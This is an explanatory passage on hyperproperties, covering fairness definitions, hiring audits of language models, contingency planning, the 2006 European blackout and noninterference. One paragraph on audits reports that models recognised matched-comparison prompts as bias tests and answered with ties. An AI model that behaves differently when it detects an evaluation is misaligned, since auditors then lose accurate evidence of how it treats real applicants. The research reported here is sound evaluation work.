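P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means that one sets the attribute to the given value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

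Their example is a car insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. The members of one ethnic group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anybody else. To make this concrete with invented numbers, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let X = U + A measure the liking for red cars. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 3. The calculation has three steps:

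1. From her data, infer the background variable: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change A from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate what follows from A: X = 2 + 0 = 2.

If the insurer charges 100 euros for each point of X, she pays 300 euros but would have paid 200 as a member of another group. This tariff is unfair although the insurer never asks about race. A tariff of 100 × (X − A) uses her race but is fair, because she pays 200 euros in either case. Kusner and colleagues conclude that leaving race out of the calculation, known as fairness through unawareness, can create unfairness where there was none.

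Comparing an ordinary matched pair gives the opposite verdict. If two drivers both have X = 3 and only one is in the group, the first tariff charges each of them 300 euros. The second charges the member 200 and the other driver 300, because it attributes one point of the member's liking for red cars to her group. So the first tariff passes the ordinary comparison and fails the counterfactual one, and the second does the reverse. Choosing between the tariffs requires deciding whether a liking for red cars may matter by itself or only as evidence of aggressiveness.

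The equations in the model determine how much of X comes from A, and Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying them is a strong assumption. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness, so two experts could propose different equations and calculate different counterfactual premiums for the same driver. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related objection that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

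### Fairness between groups and fairness in a queue

Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups. Demographic parity, for instance, requires an employer to accept the same share of applicants from each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Equality of opportunity requires equal shares only among applicants who would do well. Both depend on statistics over all cases, like the robot's mean delivery time, so a single matched pair can neither establish nor refute them.

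An employer that has 100 applicants from each of two groups and accepts 30 from each satisfies demographic parity, even if it takes the 30 best applicants from one group and draws 30 names from a hat for the other. Dwork and colleagues give examples in which parity holds but individuals are treated blatantly unfairly, including a firm that deliberately picks the wrong members of a minority to prove a point. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees approximate parity between two groups only if the groups as a whole are close under the chosen distance. If one group has much greater medical need, the clinic's lottery will give it more places.

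Counterfactual fairness is closer to parity than it first appears. In the insurance example, the fair tariff depends only on aggressiveness, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the premiums do too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) defends a general version of this claim.

Computer scientists use "fair" in a different sense when they describe schedulers. A fair scheduler eventually serves everyone who is waiting. This is a liveness property of single executions, so it doesn't involve comparing one execution with another. A pharmacist who eventually serves every customer is fair in this sense, even if friends wait less than a minute and strangers wait three hours.

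### Testing employers with pairs of résumés

Economists were comparing matched applicants before the term "hyperproperty" existed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the correspondence audit, in which an auditor writes résumés that are equivalent in every way relevant to the job but differ in a signal of race, sex or another protected characteristic, submits them, and measures the difference in treatment.

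In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and randomly assigned each one a name that sounded either White or African-American (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*). Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with an African-American name had to send about 15. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes. A better résumé also helped applicants with White names more than those with African-American names.

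An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so this experiment could not test strictly matched pairs. Random assignment makes the two sets of résumés comparable on average, and the result is a difference between averages. It shows that names influenced employers' decisions, but not which decisions would have changed if the résumé had carried a different name.

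The main objection is that a name may signal social class as well as race. An employer who rejects Lakisha may be reacting to a guess about her parents' income. The two résumés in a matched pair may then differ in more than the one input the auditor wanted to vary. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked into this and found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names.

Researchers can give a language model the same résumé under two names without the model detecting the repetition, as long as they use separate conversations. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model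 saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting that person to a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Its answers favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine had gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black names, and the other four had gaps too small to distinguish from zero.

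These gaps are group statistics, so they don't measure how often the two candidates in a pair got different answers. If only qualifications may matter, each pair with different answers is a violation, whichever candidate gets the interview. A model with 500 violations in each direction would have a gap of zero. Among the models from 2024 or later, violations ranged from 547 for Gemma-4-31B to 3,643 for Llama-3.1-8B, so even the four models with no detectable gap treated the two candidates differently in at least 2.3% of pairs.

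This count assumes that a model would give the same answer if the same candidate were submitted twice. Gao and colleagues used the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's answers and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this setting does not guarantee identical answers. Some of the pairs might therefore have received two different answers even with the same name on both résumés. Submitting every résumé twice under one name would show how many.

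The main objection to audits like this one is that the result may depend on how the auditor puts the question. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and emergency care, again with applications that differed only in the name. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Appearing first in a list raised a candidate 0.11 places in the ranking, which is comparable to the largest demographic effect they measured on rankings.

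Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can recognise a matched comparison as a test. When a ranking request contained four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models always declared a tie. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked what these requests were for, without being offered an answer, the models called them tests of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the candidates' qualifications varied as well. A tie between identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model ranks the varied applications that employers actually receive. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by showing one candidate at a time, but they used a single wording and a single answer format, and their conclusion that the bias reversed after 2023 rests on one early model.

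Vohra and Ravikiran do not claim to have shown that the models are fair. They had only 12 base applications for each field, and for lending and emergency care their ranking test was too coarse to detect a bias of the size earlier work had reported. Names are also a limited signal of an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could infer applicants' ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names, though it cautions that this does not prove any effect on hiring. An audit that changes only the name holds the other clues fixed, so it cannot detect a model that reacts to them.

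## What does it take to show that a plan works in every contingency?

Requirement A, delivery by minute 10, is simpler than the requirements on matched pairs, because each execution meets or violates it on its own. It is still difficult because every execution has to meet it, including those in contingencies. A contingency is a world state or disturbance other than the expected one, such as a broken lift. Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes plans from a description of the available actions and the goal, has terms for how much a plan guarantees and methods for finding plans that guarantee enough.

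### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three classes of plan for settings where an action can have more than one outcome. A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one of its executions, and a strong plan reaches it in all of them. A strong cyclic plan may keep retrying, but it is always possible for each execution to end, and any execution that ends has reached the goal.

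The original robot plan is weak because it delivers the parcel in executions 1 to 4 but strands it in the other four. The ramp plan, which sends the robot up a ramp when the lift is out, is strong because every execution delivers the parcel, the slowest at minute 9.

Some problems have no strong solution. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, give the examples of breaking a coconut, where a blow may have no effect, and building a house of cards, where a failed move can destroy earlier progress. No fixed number of attempts guarantees success in either case.

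Suppose the hospital closes the ramp, and the lift button responds to some presses but not to others. The robot keeps pressing it until the doors open. This plan has infinitely many executions, because the button may fail any number of times before it works. One finite graph represents them all, and Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* calls it an execution structure. A failed press leads back to the node "waiting at the doors", and a successful one leads to the ward. The plan is strong cyclic because every node has a path to the ward.

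In one execution, however, the button never works. Planners rule this execution out by assuming fairness, which Nebel and Mattmüller state as the condition that every possible effect of an action has a probability greater than 0. If each press fails half the time, regardless of earlier presses, the chance that ten in a row fail is 1 in 1,024, and it approaches zero as the robot keeps pressing. But if the robot can press only once a minute, it still cannot guarantee delivery by minute 10. The assumption is false if the button is permanently broken, and a planner who models such a button as unreliable will approve a plan that leaves the robot pressing it forever.

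Strong plans and strong cyclic plans correspond to different kinds of hyperproperty. A strong plan must reach the goal in every execution, which is a lifted trace property. For strong cyclic plans, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification*, require that every finite beginning of an execution has either reached the goal or can continue to it in some execution of the same plan. Whether five failed presses are acceptable therefore depends on the plan's other executions. If we remove every execution in which the button eventually works, the endless execution that remains violates the requirement, although the full set satisfied it. Removing executions can never make a set violate a lifted trace property, so this requirement is relational. The fairness assumption removes the endless execution instead, and each remaining execution can then be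 tested by itself again.

### Plans with and without observations

What a plan can guarantee also depends on what the robot can observe. A conformant plan uses no observations. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) defines conformant planning as the search for a sequence of actions that is guaranteed to reach the goal even though the outcomes are uncertain. A contingent plan branches on what the robot observes.

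Suppose the robot reads the ward and the diagnosis on the order before it leaves, so only the state of the lift is unknown. The ramp plan is then contingent, because the robot looks at the display beside the lift and chooses between lift and ramp. A conformant alternative is to take the ramp every time. Ordinary parcels then reach ward 1 at minute 6 and ward 2 at minute 7, and infectious parcels reach ward 1 at minute 8 and ward 2 at minute 9, whether or not the lift works.

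To check either plan, a planner can keep track of the set of all states that the world might be in, often called a belief state. Let B be this set. After an action a, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : a can lead from some state s in B to s′}.

After each observation, the planner keeps only the members of B that are compatible with what was observed. The plan is strong if B contains only goal states at the end of every branch. The table traces three plans for one parcel.

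| Plan | Possible states at the lift doors | After the robot tries to go up | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | downstairs, lift works; downstairs, lift out | upstairs, lift works; downstairs, lift out | in the ward, lift works; downstairs, lift out |
| Always the ramp | downstairs, lift works; downstairs, lift out | upstairs, lift works; upstairs, lift out | in the ward, lift works; in the ward, lift out |
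| Ramp plan, display shows "in service" | downstairs, lift works | upstairs, lift works | in the ward, lift works |
| Ramp plan, display shows "out of order" | downstairs, lift out | upstairs, lift out | in the ward, lift out |

The set of states in which the original plan can end includes one with the robot downstairs, so the plan is not strong, and the planner can identify the contingency that makes it fail. To check the deadline too, the planner adds the time to each state. It follows all executions at once, and when two of them reach the same state, it only has to follow one from there.

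Always taking the ramp adds 2 minutes when the lift works, but the robot does not need the display. The contingent plan is faster but depends on the display being right. If the display sometimes shows "in service" when the lift is out, the robot cannot rule out a broken lift from that reading, and the contingent plan can strand the parcel as the original plan did.

The ramp makes the plan succeed in every contingency, but it also makes requirement B (the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis) harder to meet. Under the original plan, only two of the four matched pairs revealed the diagnosis, because a broken lift left the board empty in the other two. Under the ramp plan, the robot posts a time even when the lift is out, and infectious parcels still arrive 2 minutes later than ordinary ones, so all four pairs reveal the diagnosis.

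### How hard it is to find such a plan

If n yes/no facts can vary, the world has 2ⁿ possible states. A robot that cannot tell which state it is in may have to deal with any nonempty set of them. Three facts give 255 such sets. With twenty facts, the number of sets has 315,653 digits.

In the worst case, the difficulty of finding a strong plan depends on how much the robot can observe. If it can observe everything, deciding whether a strong plan exists can take time that grows exponentially with n, the length of the problem's description. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved in 1999 that the problem without observations is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that planning with partial observations is complete for doubly exponential time, where the number of steps can grow like 2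 to the power of 2ⁿ. Planning with partial observations is harder than planning with none because the planner has to find a whole tree of actions, with a branch for each thing the robot might see.

These limits will remain however fast computers become, but they apply to the worst problems anyone could construct. Real problems often have a structure that planners can exploit. Cimatti and colleagues represent sets of states by logical formulas instead of listing their members. With 20 facts, the short formula "the lift is out" describes 524,288 world states, and the planner can calculate an action's effect on all of them at once. They proved that their algorithms find a plan whenever one exists, and implemented them in a planner called MBP. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) extended the approach to robots that see only part of their surroundings,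 and in its tests MBP often beat other planners by orders of magnitude. The method loses its advantage when the sets are so irregular that their formulas become almost as long as the lists.

Another common method starts with a weak plan and repairs it. The planner looks for a state that the plan can lead to but gives no instructions for, plans a route to the goal from there, and repeats this until no such state remains. Repairing the hospital's original plan this way would produce the ramp plan. But a weak plan can also lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached. If the lift can stick between floors with the robot inside, no extra branch will get the parcel delivered, and the planner has to go back and avoid the lift. Problems with many such traps are difficult for this method.

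Checking a finished plan is easier than finding one. To show that a fixed list of actions fails, you only need to name the world state and the outcomes of the actions. Anyone can then confirm the failure by following that one execution.

### Is robustness a hyperproperty?

Engineers use "robust" for two different requirements on how a plan handles disturbances. The first is that the plan succeeds in every world state. This is a lifted trace property and therefore formally a hyperproperty, but a single failed execution refutes it. The second is that a small change in the starting state causes only a small change in the outcome. This requirement is relational, because checking it means comparing executions.

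For the robot, let delay(t) be how many minutes late it sets out in execution t, and let arrival(t) be the minute in which it arrives. With everything else equal, the second requirement is that for all t and t′ in T,

|arrival(t) − arrival(t′)| ≤ K · |delay(t) − delay(t′)|,

where K is the largest factor by which the hospital allows a delay to grow. Suppose K = 2, and suppose the lift now runs to a timetable, leaving at minute 2 and minute 7. A robot that sets out on time reaches the lift at minute 1.5, leaves with it at minute 2 and arrives at minute 4. If it sets out 0.4 minutes late, it reaches the lift at minute 1.9 and still arrives at minute 4. If it sets out 0.6 minutes late, it reaches the lift at minute 2.1, has to wait until minute 7, and arrives at minute 9. The delays differ by 0.2 minutes, so the arrivals may differ by 0.4, but they differ by 5.

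In both executions the robot delivers before minute 10, so both satisfy requirement A. Neither violates the second requirement by itself, because a robot that always arrived at minute 4, or always at minute 9, would meet it. A robot that arrives at minute 12 plus its delay also satisfies the second requirement, since its arrival times never differ by more than its delays do, but it violates A in every execution.

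The second requirement becomes a trace property if the hospital sets a fixed reference time instead of comparing executions. The officer can then test "The robot arrives no more than a minute after minute 4" on each execution alone, provided the hospital chose minute 4 in advance. If the reference is instead when the robot would have arrived under the same plan without the disturbance, the officer also needs the undisturbed execution.

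### Planning for a wrong start or a wrong move

*Hyperproperties for Robotics*, by Wang, Nalluri and Pajic, deals with robots that follow a fixed list of moves and cannot correct themselves on the way. Two things can go wrong: the robot may start in the wrong place, or it may carry out a wrong move. Their scheme for a robust plan is

there is an execution π₁ such that for every execution π₂: if π₂ is close to π₁, then both reach the goal.

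For a wrong start, "close" means that π₂ uses the same moves from any start that the planner considers possible. For a wrong move, it means that π₂ has the same start and replaces at most one move of π₁ with another. (The formula printed for the wrong start joins its conditions with "and" where the general scheme has "if". Taken literally, it would require every path on the map to use the same moves.)

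Both π₁ and π₂ range over all paths on the map, not just those of one plan, so "there is" amounts to a search through candidate plans. Once the planner has picked a candidate, it can test each disturbed execution by itself, so for a given plan this form of robustness is a lifted trace property. It also matters that "there is" comes before "for all". Beutner and Finkbeiner treat requirements of the form "there is one execution such that for all others" as planning under partial observation, because whoever builds the first execution must not adapt it to the second. The robot's list likewise has to be right before anybody knows what will go wrong, as in conformant planning.

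The small example in *Hyperproperties for Robotics* has six rooms in two rows, numbered from left to right, with rooms 0, 1 and 2 below rooms 3, 4 and 5. The robot is supposed to start in room 0 and has to reach room 4 or room 5. The plan "up, then right" takes it through room 3 to room 4. If it starts in room 1 by mistake, the same moves take it through room 4 to room 5, so the plan still works. However, a wrong move can make the plan fail. If the robot starts in room 0 but goes right instead of up, it ends in room 2, and if it goes down instead of right at the second step, it ends back in room 0.

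A longer list can survive a wrong move. Suppose that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is, and that it only has to reach a goal room at some time. The list "up, right, up, right" then tolerates any single wrong move:

| What goes wrong | Rooms until the robot reaches the goal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 3, 4 |
| First move goes right | 0, 1, 2, 5 |
| First move hits a wall | 0, 0, 1, 4 |
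| Second move goes down | 0, 3, 0, 3, 4 |
| Second move hits a wall | 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 |

A single mistake in the third or fourth move does no harm, because the robot has already been in room 4. But two mistakes can make the plan fail. If the second and fourth moves both go down, the robot visits rooms 3, 0, 3 and 0 and never reaches the goal.

For larger maps, Wang and colleagues used a computer to find the plans. They wrote the requirements in the logic HyperLTL and limited the number of steps, which keeps the problem manageable. They then translated the map and the requirements into one logical formula whose unknowns are the robot's positions and moves. Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, was used to solve it. In *AutoHyper*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) explain that verification is much harder when a requirement mixes "there is" and "for all" than when it uses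 only one of them.

The test maps were square grids with obstacles, and a robot that hit an obstacle failed at once. The table shows how long Z3 took to find a plan on one core of a desktop processor.

| Grid | Maximum steps | Survives a wrong start | Survives a wrong move | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 0.24 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| 20 × 20 | 40 | 4.7 s | 5.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 40 × 40 | 80 | 49 s | 38 s | 172 s |
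| 60 × 60 | 120 | 320 s | 306 s | 244 s |

The robust paths stayed well away from obstacles, which gives the robot room for error. Five minutes is acceptable for a route that a robot will use many times, but the time grows quickly with the size of the grid. The largest grid has 36 times as many squares as the smallest, and finding a plan that still works after a wrong start took about 1,300 times as long. Wang and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the formula can grow exponentially with the number of steps and states.

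Showing that a path is the shortest requires comparing it with the paths of other plans, because a path of 18 moves may be the shortest on one map and longer than necessary on another. Wang and colleagues also looked for paths that conceal the robot's route from an observer who sees only which row it is in. Such a path needs a second one that starts in the same place, shows the observer the same rows at the same times, and also reaches the goal. On the smallest grid, the robot waited in the bottom row for two steps so that its timing would match that of the second path.

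### The European grid on 4 November 2006

Electricity grid operators have long used the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit, must not set off a cascade of further failures or cut off a large number of customers. Operators work out what would happen after each possible loss, and a single loss that leads to a cascade is enough to show that the grid fails the criterion. The criterion is therefore a lifted trace property, like requirement A.

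On the evening of 4 November 2006, a cascade in Germany cut power to more than 15 million European households. The *Final Report* of UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, names two main causes: part of the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, and the operators had not coordinated well enough.

It began in September, when a shipyard asked E.ON Netz, one of the German operators, to disconnect the 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele so that a ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea at 1 a.m. on 5 November. E.ON Netz had done this for ships several times before. It analysed the effects and found no violation of the N-1 criterion. Two neighbouring operators, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, made their own calculations and found that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz and TenneT also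 agreed to cut export capacity from E.ON Netz's grid to the Netherlands by 350 megawatts that night.

On 3 November, the shipyard asked E.ON Netz to move the disconnection three hours earlier, to 10 p.m. on 4 November, and the company provisionally agreed. UCTE reports in one passage that a new analysis at this point showed no violation, but in another that the company considered such an analysis unnecessary and relied on its experience. E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the new time only at 7 p.m. on 4 November. By then, the rules for selling transmission capacity no longer allowed the operators to reduce the exports as they had planned for the original time. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) had also found that E.ON Netz announced the change very late and had not prepared and checked it.

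The planned action was the same, but the state of the world had changed. The October calculations had shown that the grid could do without the line in the early hours of 5 November, but they could not establish that it could do so three hours earlier, with more power flowing to the Netherlands.

According to E.ON Netz, a power-flow calculation at 9:29 p.m. showed that nothing exceeded its limits. Its staff then assumed, without calculating, that the grid would also meet the N-1 criterion once the line was off. RWE TSO did run an N-1 calculation with the line disconnected and found its own grid secure, but it left out failures in E.ON Netz's grid. E.ON Netz switched off the line's two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39 p.m.

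UCTE later simulated some of the missing cases. If either the line from Bechterdissen to Elsen or the one from Elsen to Twistetal had failed just after the disconnection, the current on a third line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, would have exceeded 2,100 amperes. The protection system at RWE TSO's end would then have switched that line off immediately. Running either simulation beforehand would have shown that the plan was unsafe.

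The cascade started without either of these failures. After 10 p.m., the load on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line rose as producers and traders changed their schedules, which UCTE describes as normal at that hour. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers had not known that the line would switch off at 2,100 amperes at the far end, since the limit at their own end was 3,000. RWE TSO said it had given them the figure. At 10:10 p.m., the dispatchers connected two conductors in the Landesbergen substation, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. They had not simulated this step either, and it raised the current by 67 amperes. The line switched off two seconds later, and within about another 15 seconds the European grid had split into three parts. UCTE does not count the dispatchers' hurried decision as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was insecure before they made it.

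UCTE recommended that operators regularly run N-1 simulations while the grid is in operation, connect them to their alarm systems, and include failures outside their own areas. RWE TSO had simulated only failures of its own equipment, and had correctly found that its grid would survive them. The two failures that would have started the cascade were in E.ON Netz's grid, and E.ON Netz had run no N-1 simulation that evening.

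## How many executions does it take to expose a violation?

One simulated line failure would have shown that the switching plan of 4 November 2006 was unsafe, and one errand with the lift out of service refutes requirement A (delivery by minute 10). Refuting requirement B (the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis) takes two errands. Some requirements take more than two, and others cannot be refuted by any finite number of observations. Clarkson and Schneider classify hyperproperties by what a tester must observe to refute them.

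### Evidence that nothing can undo

Suppose the safety officer now tests the robot as a black box. She can watch an execution for as long as she likes and reset the robot at any time to start another. Whenever she stops, she has a finite set M of finite beginnings of executions. For a set T of executions, we write M ≤ T if every beginning in M is the beginning of some execution in T. A system whose set of executions is T could then have produced her evidence, although T may also contain many executions she has not seen.

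A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if

for every T ∉ H there is an M ≤ T such that, for every T′ with M ≤ T′, T′ ∉ H.

- "For every T ∉ H" means that a tester can catch every system that breaks the requirement, not just the worst offenders.
- "There is an M ≤ T" means that catching it takes finitely many executions, each watched for a finite time. Another system may require different evidence, and more of it.
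- "For every T′ with M ≤ T′" means that no system capable of producing this evidence meets the requirement. The verdict stands however the observed executions continue and whatever other executions the system has.

A hyperproperty is k-safety if it meets this definition with the added condition that |M| ≤ k. The same k must work for every T outside H. Since k is an upper limit, every 1-safety hyperproperty is also 2-safety.

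Requirement A is 1-safety. The first ten minutes of execution 5, in which the robot waits at the broken lift, are enough to expose a violation, because no plan that can begin this way always delivers in time. Clarkson and Schneider show that the 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of safety properties.

Observational determinism requires executions with the same public start to look the same to outsiders. Both it and requirement B are 2-safety properties. The first four minutes of executions 1 and 2 together refute B, because the board shows an arrival at minute 4 in one execution and is still empty in the other, where an arrival at minute 4 is no longer possible. Neither beginning refutes B alone, because the direct plan can produce one and the detour plan the other, and both plans satisfy B.

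Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019) proved in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* that a finite automaton can represent any "regular" k-safety requirement, a class that includes noninterference. The automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a sequence of symbols, and every sequence it accepts represents a violation.

### Three shares of a secret

Clarkson and Schneider use secret sharing as an example of a requirement that can take more than two executions to refute. Suppose the hospital wants to protect the one-digit code of its medicine safe. It picks two digits at random and chooses a third so that their sum ends in the code. If the code is 7, these three shares could be 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17. Somebody who knows only two shares has learned nothing about the code, because each of the ten possible values of the missing share would give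 a different code.

A computer stores these three shares and outputs one of them in each execution. The hospital requires that the computer's executions, taken together, never output all three. Three executions that each output a different share show a violation. Two executions cannot, because a compliant computer might output those two shares and never the third. The requirement is therefore 3-safety but not 2-safety. An officer who compares executions only in pairs would approve every pair from a computer that reveals the code.

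Checking every group of three can be a lot of work, since a thousand recorded executions form 166,167,000 such groups, compared with 499,500 pairs. For this requirement, though, the officer only has to tick off each share when it appears and raise the alarm when she has ticked all three.

### When no fixed number is enough

Now suppose the hospital stores many secrets, each with its own number of shares, and requires that the computer never output all the shares of any one secret. This requirement is still hypersafety. If the computer outputs all n shares of some secret, n or fewer executions are enough to show the violation, and no later execution can undo it.

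However, the requirement is not k-safety for any k, because no fixed number of executions is always enough to expose a violation. For example, 100 executions are not enough for a computer that splits a secret into 101 shares, outputs one share in each execution, and eventually outputs all 101. Any 100 of its executions leave at least one share missing, so a compliant computer could have produced them too. The same argument works for any k, with a secret split into k + 1 shares.

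For hypersafety, the number of executions may depend on the system, but for k-safety one number has to be enough for all systems. If the officer knows that no secret in her hospital has more than five shares, she never needs evidence from more than five executions. (Clarkson and Schneider's formula for this requirement takes the union of the requirements for each k, which would allow a system to give away some secrets as long as it met the requirement for one k. Their description in words, "for any k", calls for the intersection.)

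### Requirements that no finite test refutes

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if

for every finite set M of finite beginnings there is a T′ with M ≤ T′ and T′ ∈ H.

A compliant system could have produced whatever the officer has seen. This holds for lifted liveness properties such as "the robot delivers eventually". It also holds for "the robot is able to reach ward 2 by minute 5", because the robot could always do so for the first time on its next errand.

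The mean response time over all executions behaves in the same way. Suppose the hospital's booking system must respond within 1 second on average, counting every request equally, and the officer has timed ten requests that took 5 seconds each. The mean so far is 5 seconds, but the system may have another execution in which it answers 80 requests in half a second each. The mean over both is then

(10 × 5 + 80 × 0.5) / (10 + 80) = 90 / 90 = 1 second,

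and the system complies. If the ten requests had taken a minute each, 1,180 of these quick responses would have been enough. Slow responses can therefore never settle the matter. If the hospital wants a requirement that a test can refute, it can demand that every response take at most 1 second. This is 1-safety, but it also rules out a system that takes 1.1 seconds once and is fast the rest of the time.

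These results assume that the officer does not know which other executions are possible. But she may know that the robot's plan is deterministic and that the lift works in only four world states. Once she has timed those four errands, she knows that their mean is 5.5 minutes and that no further errand can change it. Clarkson and Schneider therefore also define hypersafety and hyperliveness relative to a class of systems. For example, Goguen and Meseguer's original noninterference is hypersafety relative to the class of deterministic machines, but not relative to the class of all systems.

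### For every two executions, a third

Generalized noninterference, unlike observational determinism, allows variation that outsiders can see. It requires that for all t₁ and t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T with

secret(t₃) = secret(t₁) and public(t₃) = public(t₂),

where secret(t) stands for the secret inputs of t and public(t) stands for its public inputs and outputs. Any secret that is possible at all must be compatible with anything an outsider might see.

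*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) gives an example of a short program that reads a secret number h and a public number l. If h is greater than l, the program outputs l plus an arbitrary natural number. Otherwise, it picks an arbitrary natural number and outputs the larger of that number and l. With l = 5, the output can be 5 or any larger number, whether h is 9 or 2. The program violates observational determinism, since it may output 5 when h is 9 and 8 when h is 2. But it satisfies generalized noninterference. For these two executions, that property requires a third with the secret of the first and the output of the second. The program has such an execution, because when h is 9 it can output 8 by adding 3 to l.

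The coin-tossing robot, which takes the detour on heads whatever the diagnosis, also satisfies the requirement. For ward 1 with a working lift, it has four executions:

| | Board shows minute 4 | Board shows minute 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diagnosis | possible | possible |
| Infectious diagnosis | possible | possible |

*A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) analyses such requirements by grouping executions that look alike to an outsider. Each column of the table is one group. A visitor who reads "minute 4" knows that an execution in the left column took place, but can't tell which diagnosis was made because that column contains both.

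Suppose a programmer finds the coin wasteful and goes back to the original rule, so that only infectious parcels take the detour. Two of the four executions remain, ordinary at minute 4 and infectious at minute 6, and the board reveals the diagnosis again. The programmer has settled a choice that the coin had left open, a normal step in software development called refinement. Refinement adds no new behaviour, so it can never break a trace property, but here it has removed the executions that concealed the diagnosis.

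Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing executions from a system T that satisfies a hypersafety requirement cannot produce a violation. If the remaining set T′ violated the requirement, there would be conclusive evidence M against it. Every execution in T′ is also in T, so T could have produced M too and must have violated the requirement all along. Removing executions can break generalized noninterference, so it is not hypersafety. It is hyperliveness, because one can complete any set of observations by adding the missing mixtures. If the officer has seen only ordinary parcels at minute 4 and infectious ones at minute 6, she may be watching the leaking robot, or the coin-tossing robot before the other combinations have come up.

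### Two secure systems that leak together

Engineers often check the parts of a large system separately and then connect them. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference even though the combined system violates it. McLean describes the example, which we can retell with two hospital offices, Admissions and Records.

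Each office receives confidential requests and sends a confidential reply to each. Anyone may also give an office the public command "cancel". If the office has answered every request when it handles the command, it may publicly announce "nothing to cancel", but it does not have to. An observer of either office alone cannot tell from the announcement which requests came in, because the office might have answered them all in time. The observer cannot tell from silence either, because the announcement is optional. Both offices therefore satisfy generalized noninterference.

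Now the hospital connects the offices in a loop, so that each office's replies go to the other as new requests. A confidential request that enters the loop therefore never leaves it. After Admissions deals with a "cancel" command, it passes the command to Records, which receives it at the same instant. If a confidential request is in the loop at that instant, at least one office has an unanswered request and cannot announce that there is nothing to cancel. If no confidential request has entered the loop, both offices can make this announcement. An outsider who reads both announcements therefore knows that nobody has sent a confidential request. Generalized noninterference would require an execution with a confidential request and both announcements, but no such execution exists.

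McLean adds probabilities to the example. If an office with nothing to cancel makes the announcement half the time, both announcements appear in a quarter of cases when the loop is empty and never when it contains a request. He also points out that connecting the offices can create a leak where there was none before. Even if each office alone always answers its requests before a "cancel" command arrives, a request in the loop is never finished.

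The feedback loop causes the problem. McLean proved that if one system feeds another and nothing flows back, the combination satisfies generalized noninterference whenever both parts do. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and described a way to connect systems with feedback that also preserves it.

Another solution is to choose a requirement that still holds when parts of a system are connected. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) explain in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* that in practice people verify only the parts that matter for security, so they need to know that a user cannot learn more by combining information from two of them. Their software tools, which McCullough helped to develop, use a stricter requirement called restrictiveness, which holds for the whole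 system if it holds for every part.

The officer could not have exposed the violation by watching the connected system. After a million executions in which no confidential request coincided with both announcements, the next one might still have contained that combination. We can identify the violation in McCullough's example because we know the rules of the two offices and can deduce that the combination is impossible.

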